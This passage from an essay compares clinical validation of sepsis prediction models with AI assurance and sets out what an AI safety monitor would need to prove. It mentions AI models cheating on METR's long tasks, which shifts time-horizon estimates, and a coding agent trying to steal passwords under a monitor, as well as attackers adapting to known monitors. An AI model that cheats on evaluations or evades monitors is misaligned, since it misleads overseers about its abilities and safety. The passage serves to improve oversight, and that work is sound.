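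In both Wahi's system and Yang's combination, a second component can make a decision stricter but cannot relax it. This catches more dangerous cases, but it also combines the false alarms of both components. In the first version of AgentTrust, Yang had the judge review every action that the rules did not block and kept the stricter verdict. False alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, and accuracy fell to 88.0%. False alarms are tolerable in Wahi's system because a rejected edit usually leads only to another attempt, but a chatbot user in distress may lose a helpful reply.

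## Clinical validation compared with AI assurance

Medicine has an established procedure for checking whether a prediction model's false alarms and missed cases are acceptable before people rely on it. Developers of AI systems use a looser collection of tests, documents, audits and outside reviews, known as AI assurance. The medical procedure is stricter in principle, but developers of many clinical models don't follow it, and hundreds of American hospitals used a model that fell far short of the procedure's standards.

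### The clinical path

Researchers start with a protocol that fixes the outcome and how they will measure it. For a sepsis alert, the protocol might define sepsis as a suspected infection with new organ failure, and count only alerts that come before both are present. Fixing the definition in advance stops researchers from trying several and reporting the one that makes the model look best.

They then work out how many patients they need. Riley and colleagues (2020) give several minimum sample sizes for building a regression, one of which is

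n = P/[(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)].

P is the number of coefficients, R² is the share of variation in outcomes the analyst expects the model to explain, and S sets a limit on overfitting. With S = 0.9, overfitting should exaggerate the effects by no more than about 10%. For 20 coefficients and an R² of 0.06, the formula gives about 2,900 patients, or about 200 cases if 7% of patients have the outcome. Doubling the number of coefficients doubles the number of patients needed. Testing also requires a minimum sample size. Collecting the 200 cases suggested earlier for a calibration curve takes 10,000 patients if 2% have the outcome.

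Internal validation reuses the development data, for example through bootstrapping, to estimate how much the model has overfitted. External validation then tests the unchanged model on new data. Researchers should report calibration and net benefit as well as the AUROC at both stages.

Good results on these measures do not show that patients do better. Nurses may already have noticed the patients the model flags, or they may ignore the alerts. An impact trial therefore randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model and compares patient outcomes. A hospital that keeps the model has to continue checking it and update it when patients or treatments change.

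### What the guidelines require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, with 52 subitems, that every published study of a clinical prediction model should report, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. Researchers should define the outcome, justify the sample size, explain any cut-off, describe how they handled missing data, and give confidence intervals for the model's performance, including in important subgroups. They should also explain what users should do when an input is unavailable, which many scoring cards do not specify.

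TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can comply by describing its design honestly. Under the guideline, authors should provide a formula, code or some other means of getting predictions for new patients, but they may state that access is restricted because the model is proprietary, so companies can comply without disclosing their models.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for judging quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. A reviewer decides, for instance, whether each input would have been available when a doctor needed the prediction, whether the people who assessed the outcome knew the inputs, and whether information from the test data leaked into training. The reviewer then uses the answers about testing to rate the risk of bias, meaning the potential for the reported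 performance to be systematically too high or too low.

DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting guideline for the stage between tests on stored records and a full trial, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. Researchers must describe the users and their training, how far they followed the system's advice, any errors and harms, and any changes to the system during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. A trial report must identify the version of the algorithm, explain how staff selected and entered its inputs, describe how its output affected decisions, and analyse its errors.

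These guidelines don't require a model to be readable, but American device law comes closer to doing so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction software as a medical device. Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. For this condition, in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and test results.

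A published scoring card can easily meet this condition, since a clinician can redo the sum. The developer of a longer model may offer a summary of its logic, but that gives the clinician much less to check. In the 2022 version, the FDA also reasoned that clinicians have no time for such a review when a decision is urgent, and it listed an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of software that counts as a device. PulmCCM reports that the FDA has cleared TREWS, a sepsis alert that Johns Hopkins researchers developed. A rule that clinicians can review may still be inaccurate. The pelvic-pain card described earlier is as easy to review as any rule, but it was nearly useless for its purpose.

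### How often studies fall short

Moons and colleagues say reviews have consistently found that most studies of AI prediction models are poorly conducted and reported. Common faults are small samples, poor handling of missing data, failure to deal with overfitting, and inadequate measurement of performance. Regression studies have similar problems. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of the logistic regression models for yes-or-no outcomes used fewer patients than the recommended minimum. Most studies in the 2019 review described earlier did not report calibration.

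These faults are harder to catch because there are so many models. Collins and colleagues count at least 731 studies of diagnostic and prognostic models for covid-19 in the first year of the pandemic. Few hospitals could check even a small share of these models before choosing one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals started using it. The model is a penalised logistic regression, the same kind of model used to build many scoring cards. It was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary.

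Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

At the alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709 (67%), so about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught. The other 183 had not received them, which is one patient for every 38 flagged stays.

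The same counts show that the model was useful only within a narrow range. The alert had a higher net benefit than checking nobody only if the hospital would accept more than about 7 false alarms for each case found, and above about 17, checking everyone had a higher net benefit than using the alert.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

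The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection and started treatment. This looks like a good prediction in the records but gives the doctor no new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect across 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

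| Scores included in the test | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians also ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Part of the drop may come from the method, which used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off time. Patients who developed sepsis usually did so within hours, while the others often stayed for days and so had more chances to reach a high score. Even so, the model evidently gave doctors little warning that they didn't already have.

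Epic criticised the 2021 findings, but in 2022 it released a new version of its sepsis algorithm. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits after four health systems had started using it. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

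| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which uses trees, outperformed version 1, a regression, at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. Epic also changed the outcome definition and added local training in version 2, so the comparison does not show that trees predict sepsis better than a regression.

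The last row of the table covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using scores from that period. If those patients count as missed, the Michigan threshold caught about 42% of all cases instead of 60%. Staff would also have to deal with many false alarms, because for every score above the threshold that came within 12 hours before sepsis, 20 to 34 did not.

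The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, the discredited model, four years after the Michigan study.

### AI assurance as it stands

AI companies don't follow a common sequence like this before releasing a model. When they release a large model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that reports the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Companies mostly choose the tests and write up the results themselves, and there is no shared checklist for system cards as detailed as TRIPOD+AI.

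Outside evaluators also test some models. They include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Both depend on developers for access to unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this.

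A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways, and AI developers have adopted the idea, including OpenAI in September 2026. A safety case for a coding agent might claim that a monitor would catch any attempt to steal passwords and that staff would react in time. The argument then depends on how well the monitor has been tested, which is the kind of question clinical validation is meant to settle.

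### What counts as the outcome

In medicine, researchers at least argue openly about how to define the outcome. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system and compared its scores with three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
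|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Every row uses the same model and patients, but a vendor and a critic could accurately report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85, respectively, by using different definitions. A protocol therefore has to name the definition in advance.

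An unsettled definition can change results far more in AI evaluation. METR's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

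Suppose a model tries 100 long tasks, completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The rate for tasks of this length is therefore below 50% under the first rule and above it under the other two. If the rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the task length at which it crosses 50% can be far from the length of these tasks.

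Each rule suits a different purpose. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, while someone who wants to know what the model could do if it stopped cheating might exclude those attempts. None of the three figures is much use unless the scoring rule is reported with it. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the two higher figures exceed that limit.

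### Faulty reference answers

Even with an agreed definition, the recorded outcomes can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare AI models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The share may be lower among the other 362 problems, because the auditors chose ones that models found hard. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model could therefore gain points by reproducing an accepted answer from its training data, and lose points for a different answer that was also correct.

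Labelling errors are especially harmful when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations break a rule, and that labellers recognise all 100 but mislabel 1% of the harmless ones. Their list of violations contains 199 conversations, 99 of them harmless. A perfect monitor would flag the 100 real violations and appear to miss nearly half of the 199.

Clinical labels have errors too. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic Sepsis-3 labels do not fully agree with doctors' reviews of the records. The two clinicians in the mental-health guardrail study disagreed about some labels for its crisis check. Researchers cannot remove all such disagreement, but they can report it and check whether a monitor's apparent errors are errors in the labels.

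### Samples, independence and thresholds

The version 2 study used all eligible adult visits to four health systems over a continuous period, so the test patients resembled those the model would be used on in practice. Tests of AI monitors more often use benchmarks, invented conversations or cases picked for their difficulty. GateWatch, for example, has not been tested live. Invented attacks can show whether a monitor detects them, but estimating how many false alarms it will raise in a day requires a random sample of ordinary traffic.

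Outsiders can also test a model more easily in medicine than in AI. The Michigan researchers did not need Epic's formula to test its model, because their hospital held both the scores and the patients' records. A business that rents a language model can run its own tests, but it can't see other customers' conversations or learn which attacks the developer's monitor missed. Outside evaluators can fill this gap only if the developer gives them real conversations as well as the model.

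The external validation would have been necessary even if clinicians had read the formula, because nobody could have worked out an AUROC of 0.63 from a list of coefficients. But a clinician who saw that antibiotics raised the score might have guessed that it reflected what doctors had already done instead of giving them early warning, and might have asked for the validation sooner. A readable rule needs both inspection and validation because they reveal different faults.

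Thresholds have to suit the setting. If Michigan had adopted Emory's score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. An AI monitor with one threshold for all customers has a similar problem. The selected Gemini probe described earlier raised nearly ten times as many false alarms per request on harmless security questions as on ordinary coding requests, so a security firm would get far more of them than an ordinary software company.

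AI developers also set thresholds for whole models, such as a level of hacking skill that triggers stronger safeguards. A hospital can compare a predicted 10% risk with what happened to its patients, but too few harms from AI models have been recorded to check a capability threshold this way.

### After release

Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model's performance weekly for more than five months and found no decline. Clinicians never saw the scores, which kept the scores from affecting the outcome data, as live alerts can. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert can help create a recorded case of sepsis that makes it look correct.

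When a monitor blocks a chatbot's reply, nobody learns whether that reply would have done harm. The operator can still have people review a random sample of blocked and passed replies. The operator can also run a new monitor alongside the old one before letting it block anything.

Incident reporting has gaps in both fields. American medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products to the FDA, generally within 30 days. But Pew Charitable Trusts notes in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* that there is no central reporting requirement when faulty AI keeps a patient from getting appropriate care. Some newer laws require incident reports for the largest AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.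 The EU AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

### Legal force

Journals can require TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, but neither is a law. A hospital may buy a model that no one has assessed against either, and Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated. Clinical validation and AI assurance therefore differ less in their legal status than in their methods.

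The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, will have to test accuracy, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor their systems after sale. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 and August 2028. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum false-alarm rate, and many providers can certify their own compliance.

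American measures concentrate on audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Legislators drafted California's AB 1405 to make auditors enrol with the state and to let people report auditors' misconduct. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

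An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own procedures could approve a monitor that misses two thirds of violations, as Epic's model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. An auditor using the clinical guidelines could instead ask for the outcome definition, the sample, the missed cases and the false alarms.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A sepsis model predicts one condition, but a general-purpose AI system can write software, advise patients and negotiate contracts. Each of these tasks can go wrong in many ways, so no single AUROC can describe the system's safety. The comparison with clinical validation works better for a monitor that looks for one kind of violation, though a company with twenty such monitors would need to validate each one separately.

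Unlike bacteria, attackers can read a validation study and adapt to it. A monitor that catches 95% of known attacks may catch far fewer once people learn what it looks for, so its sensitivity depends partly on the attackers in the test. A more informative test gives skilled people full knowledge of the monitor and a fixed amount of time, and measures how many get past it and how long they take. Publishing a readable rule makes this kind of test more urgent, because every attacker then has the same knowledge.

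AI models also change too quickly for validation at a clinical pace. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and the first multicentre external validation appeared in February 2026. Developers often replace a language model within months, and a probe trained on one model's activations generally has to be retrained for the next. A rule based only on tool calls may still work, but the operator has to test it again because the new model may use its tools differently.

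The worst events are too rare to measure by sampling conversations. If a harm has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs less than once in a million conversations, an evaluator would have to examine about three million at random and find no cases. Measuring a monitor's sensitivity would be even harder, because collecting 200 real cases at that rate would take about 200 million conversations. Evaluators therefore have to stage such events, and their results depend on how realistic the staging is.

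### What a monitor would have to show

These differences call for extra tests, but they don't excuse a developer from the ordinary ones. To meet the clinical standard, the people responsible for an AI monitor would have to provide:

1. A written definition of a violation, fixed before the test, with rules for borderline cases and failed attempts, and a measure of how often independent labellers agree.
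2. Enough cases for precise estimates. The clinical minimum would be about 200 violations and 200 harmless cases, but at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, it takes 100,000 harmless requests to observe about 100 false alarms.
3. A random sample of traffic from the place where the monitor will run, and a separate set of attacks by people who know how it works.
4. An external validation by outsiders, who test the finished monitor unchanged on customers, periods and attacks that played no part in building it.
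5. Sensitivity and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use, with confidence intervals and separate figures for different languages and kinds of customer. If the monitor gives a probability, they would also need a calibration plot.
6. Its net benefit compared with flagging nothing, flagging everything and using the best short rule available.
7. Results with missing inputs, such as an unrecorded user request or an LLM judge that fails to answer.
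8. A trial in live use, if possible with random assignment, that measures harm prevented, reviewers' time and the cost to wrongly blocked users.
9. A plan for monitoring and updating, with a new validation whenever the developer changes the monitor or the model it watches.
10. A record of known misses and wrongful blocks, with a deadline for reporting serious ones to a body outside the company.
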